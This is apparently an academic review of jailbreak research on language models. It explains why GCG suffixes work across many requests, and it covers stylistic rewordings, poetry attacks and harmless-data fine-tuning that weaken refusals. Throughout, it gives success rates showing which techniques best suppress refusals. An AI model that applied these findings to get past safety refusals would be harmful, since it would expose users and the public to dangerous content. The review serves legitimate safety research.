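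Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads these activations from a wider set of heads and needs no additional training. On ten collections of harmful and harmless prompts, the Llama-3-8B version averaged 0.888 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly above a dedicated safety classifier at 0.880. On the collection that includes GCG attacks, the detector scored higher than the models' own refusals on Gemma-2B (0.916 to 0.737) and Llama-3-8B (0.891 to 0.864), but lower on Llama-2-7B (0.797 to 0.832). How much of the signal remains under a GCG suffix may therefore vary a lot between models.

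The division between vulnerable early heads and robust middle ones may not hold for every attack either. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) selected the eight heads in Llama-2 with the most influence on safety for each prompt and found that jailbreaks greatly reduced their combined influence. Different attacks weakened different heads, and one group of attacks almost completely bypassed head 12.1, which is presumably in the middle layers. Yin and colleagues pooled four kinds of attack, so their averages could hide such differences. Repeating their analysis with GCG suffixes alone would show which heads a suffix affects, and whether a suffix that works on many requests affects the same heads each time.

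## Why one suffix works on many requests: comparisons across suffixes

Knockout, patching and suppression show what a working suffix depends on, but not why some suffixes work on hundreds of requests and others on only a handful. To study that, researchers compare many suffixes produced by the same kind of search and look for properties that correlate with universality.

### Strong suffixes and weak requests

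Ben-Tov and colleagues' best suffixes for Gemma2-2B worked on 20% to 60% of requests, although GCG had tuned each on a single request. The collection's 1,200 or so suffixes come from 300 searches, because the researchers also kept strings from intermediate steps, so many of the suffixes are probably similar to each other.

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found an even more universal suffix. They used GCG to tune one suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests, then tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama-2, only 34% of the suffixes worked on their own request, but the best one worked on 88% of the requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

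Choosing the best of 50 suffixes and scoring it on the same requests used to choose it inflates its success rate. But the team also averaged over all pairs of suffix and request, without choosing a best suffix, and this average was higher than the success rate when each suffix was used on the request it was tuned for. In these tests, an attacker who wanted an answer to one request would have done better, on average, with a suffix tuned for a different, randomly chosen request.

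Huang and colleagues offer three explanations. First, GCG depends heavily on luck. When they restarted it with ten random seeds, the universality of the resulting suffixes varied a lot. Second, some requests consistently produced better suffixes than others. Third, the objective may be hard to optimise for a given request, so that a search aimed at a different request finds a better suffix. They add that with a perfect search, no other suffix could do better on a request than the one tuned for it. This assumes that the objective and the judge measure the same thing, but GCG maximises the probability of a fixed opening, while the judge scores the whole reply. Even the best suffix for the opening could therefore fail.

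*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* reports the largest comparison. The researchers ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests for each of four models, which produced 10,000 suffixes per model. Pairing each suffix with the 99 requests it was not tuned for gave 990,000 pairs per model. Some requests could be jailbroken with many different suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. Other suffixes failed on the request they were tuned for but worked on different ones.

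If a suffix exploited something particular about its own request, it should work best on similar requests. To test this, the researchers modelled the probability $p$ that a suffix breaks a new request as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta\,\mathrm{sim} + u_{\text{new}} + v_{\text{suffix}} + w_{\text{own}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity in meaning between the new request and the suffix's own request. The other terms allow some new requests to be easier to break, some suffixes to be stronger, and some requests to produce stronger suffixes. Similarity accounted for at most 4.8% of the variation on any model, while all the terms together accounted for between 61% and 79%. An attack's success therefore depends much more on which suffix and request are combined than on how similar the two requests are. We would expect this if each suffix had its own strength and each request its own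 resistance.

Transfer between models probably needs a separate explanation. Huang and colleagues' best suffix for transfer to Mistral-v0.1 worked on 92% of requests, compared with 54% when each suffix was used only on its own request. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer depends on how similarly two models represent their inputs. Training one model on another's harmless outputs made the two more alike, and jailbreaks then transferred more often. This doesn't explain why a suffix works on many requests to the same model.

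### Hijacking and universality

Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that a suffix's strength comes from hijacking, an abnormally high dominance score at the template tokens. They measured hijacking for 350 suffixes on 30 requests and compared it with each suffix's universality. At layer 20 of 26 in Gemma2-2B, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). In a Qwen2.5 model, the correlation was 0.62.

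Squaring the correlation of 0.55 suggests that the ranking by hijacking accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in the ranking by universality. Some of the remaining 70% must be noise, since 30 requests give only an estimate of how strongly a suffix hijacks, but other causes could account for much of it. The interval around the correlation may also be too narrow. It is almost exactly what the standard formula gives for 350 independent suffixes, and if several came from the same search, they were not independent.

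A high dominance score, like other measurements at the last template token, could be a result of the attack's success rather than a cause of it. Universal suffixes succeed more often, so this alone would raise their average scores. Ben-Tov and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis with failed attacks only. The correlation persisted, so universal suffixes hijack more strongly even when the model refuses.

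This is a better control than any in the studies that compare hidden states before a refusal with those before an answer. It is still imperfect, because a universal suffix that fails may have brought the model close to complying, while a weak one may have had no effect. Matching the failed attacks by the probability of refusal would correct for this. Another bias probably works in the opposite direction, because a universal suffix fails mainly on the most resistant requests. If those requests contribute more to the template tokens, they should lower the suffix's dominance score.

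The relationship seems at least partly causal, because when Ben-Tov and colleagues rewarded attention from the template tokens to the suffix during the search, average universality rose on all three of their models.

### How the model can still answer the request

Hijacking would explain universality. If the suffix supplies most of the attention output at the last template token, changing the request barely changes the total. For example, if one request contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0 without a suffix. If a suffix adds (3, 4) to both, the totals are (4, 4) and (3, 5), with a similarity of 0.97. A model that starts to comply from one of these states will probably do so from the other.

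The example assumes that the suffix contributes the same vector after every request. But its contribution can vary, because the suffix tokens come after the request and can attend to it. The dominance score would not reveal this variation, since it measures the size of the contribution on one prompt at a time. Recording the suffix's contribution after many different requests would show how much it varies. If the argument is right, the contributions of universal suffixes should be large and similar across requests.

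The model can still answer the particular request. As in the patching experiment, later tokens can attend to the request directly, and the suffix tokens may also pass on some of its content.

A suffix could therefore be too dominant. If it outweighed the request throughout the reply, the model might agree to help and then write about something else, which a good judge would count as a failure. The most universal suffixes would be those that dominate the start of the reply but still let the model read the request after that. This may be one reason why hijacking at the template tokens predicts universality only moderately well.

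### Attention sinks and the refusal direction

Another possibility is that suffix tokens attract attention whatever the request contains. In most language models, certain tokens, called attention sinks, draw far more attention than their meaning warrants. The best-known is the token that marks the beginning of the text, but punctuation and chat tokens can also act as sinks. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues identified another class that differs fundamentally from the familiar kind. It would therefore not be unusual for sinks to form in the middle of a prompt.

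*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that suffix tokens tend to become attention sinks and that this affects whether attacks work. Strengthening these sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. The first figure has to be a relative change, such as a rise from 20% to 75%. If the second is also relative, it would match a drop from 50% to 8%. Both figures are maximums, so typical effects were smaller.

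The paper traces the effect to the refusal direction. The sink tokens cause changes along this direction that add up across layers, until the residual stream no longer points clearly towards refusal. The study is about attack success in general, not universality. But a token that attracts attention regardless of content should do so after almost any request, so sinks could easily explain why a suffix is universal.

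The comparison of 10,000 suffixes per model provides more detail on the refusal direction. For each pair of request and suffix, the researchers divided the change in the model's internal state into two parts. With $a$ for the state after the request alone, $a'$ for the state after the request and suffix, and $v$ for the refusal direction, the push is

$$\Delta = \langle a, v\rangle - \langle a', v\rangle$$

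A large positive push means the suffix moved the state away from refusal. The orthogonal shift is the length of the part of the change at right angles to $v$. The researchers used these quantities to predict success on requests the suffix was not tuned for. The table lists their coefficients as odds ratios, so a value of 13 means that an increase of one standard deviation in that quantity multiplies the odds of success by 13.

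| Model | Push, alone | Orthogonal shift, alone | Push, joint model | Orthogonal shift, joint model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 13 | 4.2 | 21 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 18 | 1.1 | 32 | 0.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 35 | 13 | 37 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

On its own, a large orthogonal shift predicts success on most of the models. Once the regression also includes the push away from refusal, the orthogonal shift matters much less, and on Vicuna and Llama-2 it is associated with failure. A suffix that changes the state a lot seems to succeed mainly because part of that change points away from refusal. The same may be true of hijacking. The dominance score measures the size of a suffix's contribution without regard to refusal, so it may predict universality largely because suffixes with large contributions also tend to push strongly away from refusal. A regression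 that includes both the dominance score and the push would test this.

The researchers measured the push at the end of the instruction, so a large push may partly reflect success. This is the weakness that the control with failed attacks was meant to address. They also tried to change the push directly by adding a reward for it to GCG on Llama-3.2. The best of six settings raised the number of successes from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 pairs (1.4% to 2.1%), and the two strongest settings lowered it.

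Huang and colleagues got a much larger effect from a similar idea. They added a penalty for activation along the refusal direction to the search. On Llama-3, the share of suffixes that worked on their own request rose from 2% to 50%, and to 58% when they also replaced the standard target opening.

Restoring the refusal direction makes attacks less likely to succeed. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a defence that amplifies this direction whenever a detector finds signs of harm. The detector flagged all 100 GCG attacks on Mistral-7B, and the attack success rate fell from 41% to 18%, with no increase in refusals of harmless requests. The refusal direction therefore plays a causal role, although amplifying it did not stop all the attacks.

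The request also matters. On three of the four models in the large comparison, requests that activated the refusal direction more strongly without a suffix were harder to jailbreak. On Vicuna, this activation predicted attack success better than the push did. The researchers also reworded requests to change how strongly they activated the direction, but the correlations with attack success were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2.

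### Suffixes made without seeing the request

Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *SALSA*, asked whether an effective suffix has to fit its request. They trained a small generator on 1,686 of the GCG suffixes published by Ben-Tov and colleagues. The generator produces new suffixes without any information about the request. The training suffixes were tuned on different models from the ones tested, so the results depend on transfer between models as well as universality.

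On Llama-2-13B, the attack succeeded on 96% of 100 AdvBench requests. An earlier generator that does take the request into account reached 99%. But a request counted as broken in these figures if any of 100 suffixes worked on it. With one suffix per request, the new generator's success rate was 5%.

If every suffix had a 5% chance of working on any given request, trying $n$ suffixes on each request would succeed on a fraction $1 - 0.95^n$ of the requests.

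| Tries per request | Requests broken | Expected at 5% per try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The match is close up to 25 tries. After that the attack falls behind, as expected if some requests are harder than others. The curve would look the same whether about 5% of the suffixes work on nearly every request, or each request has its own 5% that work and no suffix works on many requests. Rajput and colleagues conclude that suffixes share a general adversarial structure, but their test shows only that an attacker can find a working suffix without looking at the request. Trying every generated suffix on every request would distinguish the two explanations.

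The judge's errors also add up over so many tries. If a judge wrongly marked 1% of replies as successful jailbreaks, it would count about 63% of requests as jailbroken after 100 tries each, even if no attack had worked. On a different set of 100 requests, one judge gave a success rate of 85% and another gave 97%.

Human ratings suggest that many of the successes are real. Four researchers rated replies from Mistral-7B to 20 requests, all of which the judge had counted as successful attacks. On a scale from 1 to 5, replies obtained with suffixes made without seeing the request averaged 4.62 for relevance and 4.26 for harmfulness, compared with 3.62 and 3.79 for the generator that sees the request. The sample is small, but it shows that a suffix made without seeing the request can still leave the model able to answer it in detail.

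### Putting the string in front

All these studies put the string after the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) also ran GCG with the string in front. They tuned strings for 100 AdvBench requests on five models with about seven billion parameters and used GPT-4 as the judge. Neither position was better overall. On Qwen2.5, strings in front succeeded 60% of the time and strings at the end 45%. On Mistral, the rates were 71% in front and 94% at the end. The difference was eight percentage points or less on the other three models.

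The researchers then examined successful attacks on Llama-2 and measured the average attention from the opening words of the reply to the string and to the request. When the string came last, it received more attention than the request in the later layers. When it came first, the request received more attention in most layers, but the attacks still worked. The other models showed the same pattern. Evidently, a string doesn't have to draw attention away from the request to cause a jailbreak.

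This is hard to explain by attention alone, but it doesn't contradict the hijacking results. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention weights from the reply, while the dominance score measures contributions at the template tokens. Unlike a suffix, a string placed before the request can also change how the model represents the request, because the request tokens come after the string and can attend to it. The template tokens might then take most of their information from a representation of the request that the string has altered.

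Each of these strings was tuned and tested on a single request, so nobody knows whether strings placed before the request can be as universal as suffixes. If they can, and the request still receives most of the attention, hijacking would be one of several ways to make a string universal.

The researchers also tried each string both before and after the request. Moving a suffix to the front rarely jailbroke the model it was tuned for on additional requests, but it could jailbreak other models on many more. Suffixes tuned on Llama-2 jailbroke Vicuna on 24% of requests in their original position, and on 73% when success in either position counted. Part of that increase may come from trying twice, since Vicuna answers some harmful requests anyway.

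### Where the explanations could disagree

Four measures now support the idea that a suffix outweighs the request, and they measure different things.

| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation test | Similarity between final hidden states | How the model reached the state |
| Dominance score | Size of a contribution to the last template token | Whether the contribution favours refusal |
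| Attention sink | Attention that a token draws from later tokens | What the token contributes |
| Push | Movement away from the refusal direction | Which tokens caused the movement |

An attention sink does not always dominate. Suppose a suffix gets an attention weight of 0.6 and its transformed vector has a length of 0.5, while the request gets a weight of 0.2 and its vector has a length of 5. The suffix then contributes a vector of length 0.3 and the request one of length 1. The suffix is the stronger sink, but the request will have the higher dominance score if both vectors point in roughly the same direction. Such a suffix might still help an attack by taking attention away from the request. A dominance score computed only from the suffix's share would not capture this effect.

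Sinks draw attention from every later token, including those in the reply, so they can also affect more of the process than hijacking, which concerns only the template tokens. The two explanations would largely describe the same thing if amplifying sinks at the template tokens alone raised attack success as much as amplifying them everywhere, but not if most of the effect came from the reply.

A suffix that writes a lot to the template tokens without affecting refusal would score high on dominance but low on push. The Poem suffix on Llama2 may be an example, since it controls the style of harmless replies but leaves refusals intact, though its dominance score is unknown. Such a suffix would count as weak on harmful requests in the correlation test, even if it supplied most of the attention output, because the model would still refuse.

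The evidence is strongest for the push away from refusal, since changes in both directions affect it. Hijacking is the best candidate for how a suffix produces that push, and it is the measure researchers have tied most directly to universality. Sinks may explain why the suffix gets so much attention. None of this requires a recognisable style. A style could help a suffix make a large and consistent contribution, but the comparisons across suffixes did not look for one.

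### Newer models

Universal suffixes are harder to find for newer models. With the same search budget, the GCG attacks in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* succeeded on 41% of requests on Mistral-7B, 6.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and none on Llama-3.1-8B. The Mistral rate was only 16% when scored by a different judge. The explanations also fit newer models less well. In the comparison of 10,000 suffixes per model, the push, the orthogonal shift and the request's own activation together accounted for 50% to 69% of the variation on three models but only 19% on Llama-3.2, the newest.

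Plain GCG suffixes do badly on commercial models too. Huang and colleagues' best suffix from Llama-3 worked on 2% of 50 new requests on GPT-4o. Adding the penalty on the refusal direction raised this to 22%, and combining the penalty with AutoDAN, which builds readable prompts, raised it to 76%. That combination also worked on 66% of requests on o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025. Rajput and colleagues' generated suffixes worked on 45% of requests on GPT-4o, but with 100 tries per request. All these commercial models are well behind the frontier of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about whether universal suffixes still work on frontier models.

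In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) found that the larger models they tested resisted both ordinary suffix attacks and attacks aimed at internal activations. Their computing power was limited, so a longer search might have succeeded. A failed search also doesn't show that the weakness is gone. For example, GCG finds few working strings of real tokens for Llama3-8B, but Zhao and colleagues' embedding suffix for numbered points broke most of that model's refusals.

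## A survey of style wording in harmful requests across 36 models

All the suffixes discussed so far came from an automated search. If harmless styles can compete with refusal, as the features hypothesis proposes, ordinary words that ask for a style should also weaken refusals, at least slightly. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni et al., 2025) looked for this effect in harmful requests that other researchers had published. Mistral-Nemo, for example, refused the phrase "chemical warfare agents" but complied with "create a list of chemical warfare agents".

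### Requests with and without the style phrase

The team took requests from seven public collections, including AdvBench and the medical ethics set MedSafetyBench. They had GPT-4o reduce each request to its core intent, using only words from the original, and treated whatever it removed as the style phrase. A second model checked the results, and the researchers inspected 100 by hand. They dropped the 4% of requests from which GPT-4o removed nothing, leaving 2,134.

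They then gave both versions of every request to 36 chat models from seven families, with GPT-4o as the judge. They call the difference between the two success rates ASR inflation:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{ASR}(\text{style phrase and intent}) - \mathrm{ASR}(\text{intent alone})$$

It was positive for 32 of the 36 models, and a paired t-test gave p = 0.0002. That p-value probably overstates the certainty, because models from the same family share data and training methods and so aren't independent. Two other judges produced similar results, so the choice of judge seems to matter little here.

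Mistral models showed the most inflation, followed by DeepSeek, OLMo, Qwen and the only GPT model, GPT-4o mini. Inflation was lower or even negative in the Gemma and Llama families, which probably include most of the four exceptions. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted inflation. The three DeepSeek models are Llama and Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, yet as a group they showed more inflation than either of those families. This is weak evidence, from only three models, that training matters more than architecture.

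### What else the phrase changes

Many of the cuts removed more than style, although Xiao and colleagues describe the style phrases as irrelevant to the harmful intent. Their description is roughly true of "create a list of". But a request to write a script that exploits software vulnerabilities became "Exploit vulnerabilities in a software or operating system", which no longer mentions code. A request for a protocol to test lithium on undiagnosed patients without their consent no longer mentioned a protocol or said that the patients were undiagnosed.

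A model can answer such a fragment with generalities, which the judge would probably count as a failed attack even though the model didn't refuse. Some of the inflation may therefore come from models answering vaguer requests more vaguely. Separate refusal rates for the two versions would show how much. The team concludes that benchmarks report inflated ASRs, but one could equally say that shortening the requests deflated them, since a real attacker presumably wants the script.

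Shortening can also make a request blunter, as when the question "How can I kill a person?" became the command "Kill a person". Two later studies found that models respond strongly to such changes. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested 647 requests on Gemma-4-31B at three levels of explicitness, with eight tries each. The model answered 52.6% of the indirect versions at least once, but only 1.9% of the blunt ones. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered when softer, 297 got at least one answer that two separate graders both rated harmful, judged against the original request.

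A request's grammatical form also affects whether models answer it. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms and gave them to 16 models, counting a request as answered if any of ten tries succeeded. The conditional form was the most effective on every model, raising the ASR by 15 to 71 percentage points over the command form. When they amplified an internal feature associated with imperative verbs in a small Gemma model, it refused every harmful non-command that it had previously answered. Amplifying random features made it refuse only 18% of them.

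Some of the ASR inflation could therefore come from turning questions into commands. This can't explain the inflation for requests that were already commands, such as "create a list of" or "write a script". But because of this possible confound, the survey is stronger evidence that wording affects refusals than that style in particular does.

### Adding a style to a fixed intent

The team's controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. They chose 50 harmful intents by hand and added a phrase for one of six styles, such as "Write a poem to". The intent stayed the same, so the requests lost no specific details.

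| Style requested | Average change in ASR across 36 models |
| --- | --- |
| List | +1.5 points |
| Code | +3.5 points |
| Legal document | +5.1 points |
| Poem | +10.2 points |
| News story | +13.4 points |
| Shakespearean English | +28.7 points |

All six averages rose, but the ASR did not rise on every model. The Shakespearean style raised it on 31 of the 36 models and the legal style on only 16. With 50 intents, the average increase for lists was less than one extra success per model.

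The experiments on the Structure suffix lacked a control in which the model was simply asked for a list, and the survey comes close to providing one. The Structure suffix made Llama2 answer most harmful requests, whereas simply asking for a list hardly changed the average model's behaviour. Asking for a poem also raised the ASR more than asking for a list did, which reverses the order found in the suffix experiments. The comparison is rough because the survey averages over many models, only three of which are Llama-2 chat models. Still, it makes it unlikely that a list layout alone explains the suffix's success.

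The suffix may instead work by fixing the first token of the reply, and an experiment on multiple-choice questions suggests that this could be enough to suppress refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) selected 154 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. Given just the question and its four options, the model had a probability of about 0.5 of starting its reply with "I", as nearly all its refusals do. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter lowered that probability to about 0.05. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice, without asking for only a letter, had much less effect.

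They also tested whether choosing a letter competes with refusing inside the model. Switching off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters raised the probability of "I" from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. On Qwen3-8B, the instruction worked similarly, but switching off heads did not restore refusals.

Here a harmless format instruction clearly stops one model from refusing the same request. But the instruction also forbids the word "I", so the model can't begin its usual refusal without breaking it. A single letter also reveals less than a written explanation, which may give the model less reason to refuse. Few style phrases are this restrictive. A request for a poem, for example, lets the model start with any word.

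### Attention and training data

Xiao and colleagues looked for properties associated with ASR inflation. For each model except GPT-4o mini, they averaged the attention weights on the style phrase's tokens and subtracted the average for the intent's tokens. Models with a larger difference tended to show more inflation (Spearman correlation 0.456, p = 0.006). Mistral models generally had the largest difference and Gemma models the smallest.

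The result fits the idea that a style can outweigh a request, but it is a correlation across models. Mistral and Gemma differ in many other ways, including their safety training, and any of these differences could affect both measurements. The correlation also doesn't test the hypothesis's prediction that, within a single model, attacks succeed more often on requests where the style phrase has more influence.

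MedSafetyBench is a partial counterexample. Style phrases raised the ASR on that collection for 34 of the 36 models, as many as on any other, yet the average attention difference was only 0.001 and did not correlate significantly with inflation. A style phrase can apparently help an attack without drawing more attention than the intent. The correlation also failed on XSTest, but there the requests are so overt that the average ASR was only 3%, which left little room for differences between models.

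Attention weights are also a poor measure of influence. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied a different stylistic attack, harmful requests rewritten as poems. They summarised the attention that Qwen3-14B gave to various parts of the prompt while it wrote its reply, and trained simple classifiers on the summaries. The classifiers could tell poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but they predicted whether the reply would be unsafe with only about 66% accuracy for poems and 67% for prose.

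The second correlate is how common a style phrase is in the training data, which is public for the OLMo family. Xiao and colleagues counted how often the word pairs in each phrase occurred in the data used to teach OLMo models to follow instructions. Phrases that raised the ASR contained more common pairs than phrases on requests where the attack still failed. They suggest that a model learns to associate familiar styles with harmless requests, which they also tested by fine-tuning. The counts alone can't establish this, because the phrase may depend on the topic of the request. If people often ask for articles when they want disinformation and for instructions when they want weapons, the phrases would have different ASRs even if the model ignored them.

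Familiarity can't fully explain the results either. Shakespearean English is presumably rare in instruction data, but it had the largest effect of the six styles. Klerings and colleagues found that commands make up 59% to 87% of the prompts in the training data of three open model families, yet models refuse harmful commands most reliably. The effect of a wording probably depends on whether it occurred alongside refusals or alongside help. When the same team trained a Llama model with safety examples written only as commands, the model refused all the harmful commands in their test but answered 85% of the conditional versions.

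### Asking for verse and writing in verse

The Poem suffix rarely broke refusals on Llama2 or Llama3. But Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that poetry breaks refusals on most of the leading models of late 2025. They wrote 20 harmful requests as poems, in English and Italian, and these succeeded 62% of the time across 25 models. They also had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard benchmark into verse. The average ASR rose from 8.1% for the prose versions to 43.1% for the poems. Three language models judged the responses by majority vote, and humans checked a sample. The larger test is better evidence because every poem has a prose counterpart.

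The results don't conflict, because the suffix calls for a verse reply to a plain prose request, while the poetry study puts the request itself in verse and doesn't require a verse reply. Sorokoletova and colleagues, who include several of the poetry study's researchers, published instructions for converting these benchmark requests into poems. The instructions had each poem specify that the answer should not rhyme. Like the suffix, the survey's phrase "Write a poem to" calls for a reply in verse, and its results were similarly modest.

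| Test | Request | Reply sought | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poem token suffix on Llama2 | prose | verse | ASR stayed at 0% |
| "Write a poem to", 36 models | prose | verse | average rise of 10.2 points |
| Requests rewritten as poems, 25 models | verse | prose | average rise of 35.0 points |

The tests used different models, requests and judges, so only large differences between their results are informative. Results in the poetry study also varied widely by developer. The ASR rose from 9.9% to 72.0% on DeepSeek's models and from 8.3% to 46.5% on Meta's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% on OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% on Anthropic's. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a slightly lower ASR with poems than with prose. Meta's models in that study were from the Llama 4 generation, so a model family that style phrases barely affect in the survey can still be vulnerable to requests in verse.

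*Adversarial Poetry* and its sequel on folktales, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), distinguish mismatched generalisation, where a model understands a request in an unusual form but fails to apply its safety training to it, from competing objectives, where the prompt sets the model a task that conflicts with refusing. The sequel assigns poems mainly to the first and tales mainly to the second, but says that both probably operate in each. By the same reasoning, asking for a reply in verse would create a competing objective, which is much closer to the idea of a feature that outweighs the request. Writing the request in verse changes the request itself, so there may be no separate request for such a feature to outweigh.

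It isn't clear that verse itself is the cause even then. The published conversion instructions asked for poems that would mask the original request, and the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. Sorokoletova and colleagues took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests and added or removed one poetic device at a time. Removing rhyme led the model to refuse 5 of the 30 poems. Adding rhyme to the prose led it to answer 7 of the 30 requests it had refused, but the researchers traced all seven to harmful words they had replaced to make the lines rhyme. No single device was decisive. In the tests of word choice, only moving the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems consistently changed the safety of the replies.

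## Fine-tuning experiments: how harmless data can weaken refusals

In every experiment so far, the feature that competed with the refusal was in the prompt. A model can also learn a competing feature through fine-tuning, when a developer or customer trains a finished chat model a little further on their own examples to teach it a house style or a specialised task. Researchers have known since 2023 that this can weaken refusals. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), a policy brief about an early study of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat, reported that common harmless datasets weaken safety to some extent. The features hypothesis predicts that harmless examples that share a strong feature will weaken safety much more than the same number of ordinary ones.

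### How a habit learned on harmless prompts reaches harmful ones

Fine-tuning makes a set of target replies more probable. It minimises the same loss that *Unleashing the Unseen* used to extract suffixes, but it changes the model's weights instead of adding a suffix.

The same weights process every prompt, so training on one set of prompts can change the replies to others. If every target reply is a numbered list, making "1" a more likely first token on all prompts lowers the loss. Suppose that before training, the logit of "I", which opens "I cannot", is 6 higher than the logit of "1" on a harmful request, so the odds favour "I" by about 400 to 1. If training raises the logit of "1" by 9 on all prompts, the odds become about 20 to 1 in favour of "1". The training data contain no harmful requests followed by refusals, so nothing in them corrects this change. Once a reply has started as a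 list, ordinary safety training does little to stop the model from continuing it.

### Five models and five datasets

The third experiment in *Unleashing the Unseen* tested the prediction on two open models and three commercial ones. The team fine-tuned each model separately on five datasets of 1,000 harmless examples. The control was a random sample of Alpaca. Two others were the Poem and Structure datasets from the suffix experiments, and the last two, with repetitive and BASIC-style replies, came from the team's work on attack suffixes. The team used GPT-4 to filter harmful content out of the four styled datasets. Before fine-tuning, the ASR was 0% on all five models.

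| Model | Random Alpaca | Poem | Structure | Repetition | BASIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 20.2% | 14.2% | 80.4% | 89.0% | 52.3% |
| Llama3-guard | 21.9% | 12.3% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.1% | 0.09% | 99.0% | 75.4% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 6.3% | 75.2% | 70.2% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 4.9% | 72.7% | 73.5% | 99.2% |

The team uses the name "Llama3-guard", which normally refers to a safety classifier, so it is unclear exactly which model they trained. The 0.09% for GPT-3.5 is probably a misprint, since even one success in 520 requests would be 0.19%.

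The comparison is clearest on GPT-4o, where a thousand ordinary examples left refusals almost intact but a thousand numbered lists removed most of them. Fine-tuning alone therefore can't be the cause. On Llama2, ordinary data also weakened refusals somewhat, but the Structure data weakened them about four times as much. The Poem data weakened refusals less than ordinary data did on both open models. Llama2-7B-Chat wrote the replies in both the Poem and Structure datasets, so the gap between their effects isn't due to which model wrote the replies.

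The team did not report how often the fine-tuned models wrote verse or lists on new harmless prompts, so Poem may have failed because the models learned verse less thoroughly than lists. The style induction rates ruled out a similar explanation in the suffix experiments.

They also argue that the two datasets linked to attack suffixes are more strongly tied to harmfulness, but the table gives little support for this. The BASIC data did more damage than the Structure data only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and on Llama2 it did 28 percentage points less. The repetition data did more damage than the Structure data only on Llama2 and, by less than one point, on GPT-4o. Because of their origin, these two datasets could also differ from ordinary text in ways a reader wouldn't notice. The Structure result is therefore better evidence that a plain, recognisable style is enough to weaken refusals.

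### Whether customers can still do this

Training a model towards a style is a normal use of fine-tuning services. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide says the resulting model more reliably produces the customer's "desired style and content", and recommends starting with 50 examples. A customer who wanted numbered answers could have built a dataset like Structure in good faith.

That customer probably could no longer run the experiment at OpenAI. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it stopped accepting them from those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and all their fine-tuned versions shut down on 14 January, and nobody will be able to repeat the experiment on those models through the standard service after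 that.

Other companies still offer fine-tuning. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Fine-tuning* guide included instructions for training OpenAI models on its Azure platform. According to the software company Tessl, Google offers fine-tuning for Gemini, and Amazon offers it for Anthropic's Claude.

It is less clear whether these services would accept the Structure data. In 2025, Microsoft was rejecting training data with harmful content, but a list of primary colours would pass that filter. It then tested the finished model for harmful replies, which might reveal the damage. OpenAI apparently ran similar tests. In a forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a version of GPT-4.1 mini trained to plan data analyses had failed OpenAI's safety checks, although the same data had passed before. OpenAI then made a change to prevent this, so the failure may have been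 a false alarm. Subtle damage is also hard to detect. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an auditing agent that caught 56.2% of deliberate attacks with a 1% false positive rate, but still had difficulty detecting unintended damage from harmless data.

### When the training style matches the request

In the third experiment, the models learned to use the style even though the prompts never asked for it. Xiao and colleagues, who ran the survey of 36 models, studied the more common case in which the user asks for a style and gets it. They took 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, reduced each to its core intent, and added a request for a list or a poem, either before or after the intent. GPT-4o wrote the replies. Of two other versions, one kept the original varied wording and another had no style phrase. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different versions and tested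 each resulting model on 2,134 harmful requests in all six forms. They ran everything three times and averaged the results.

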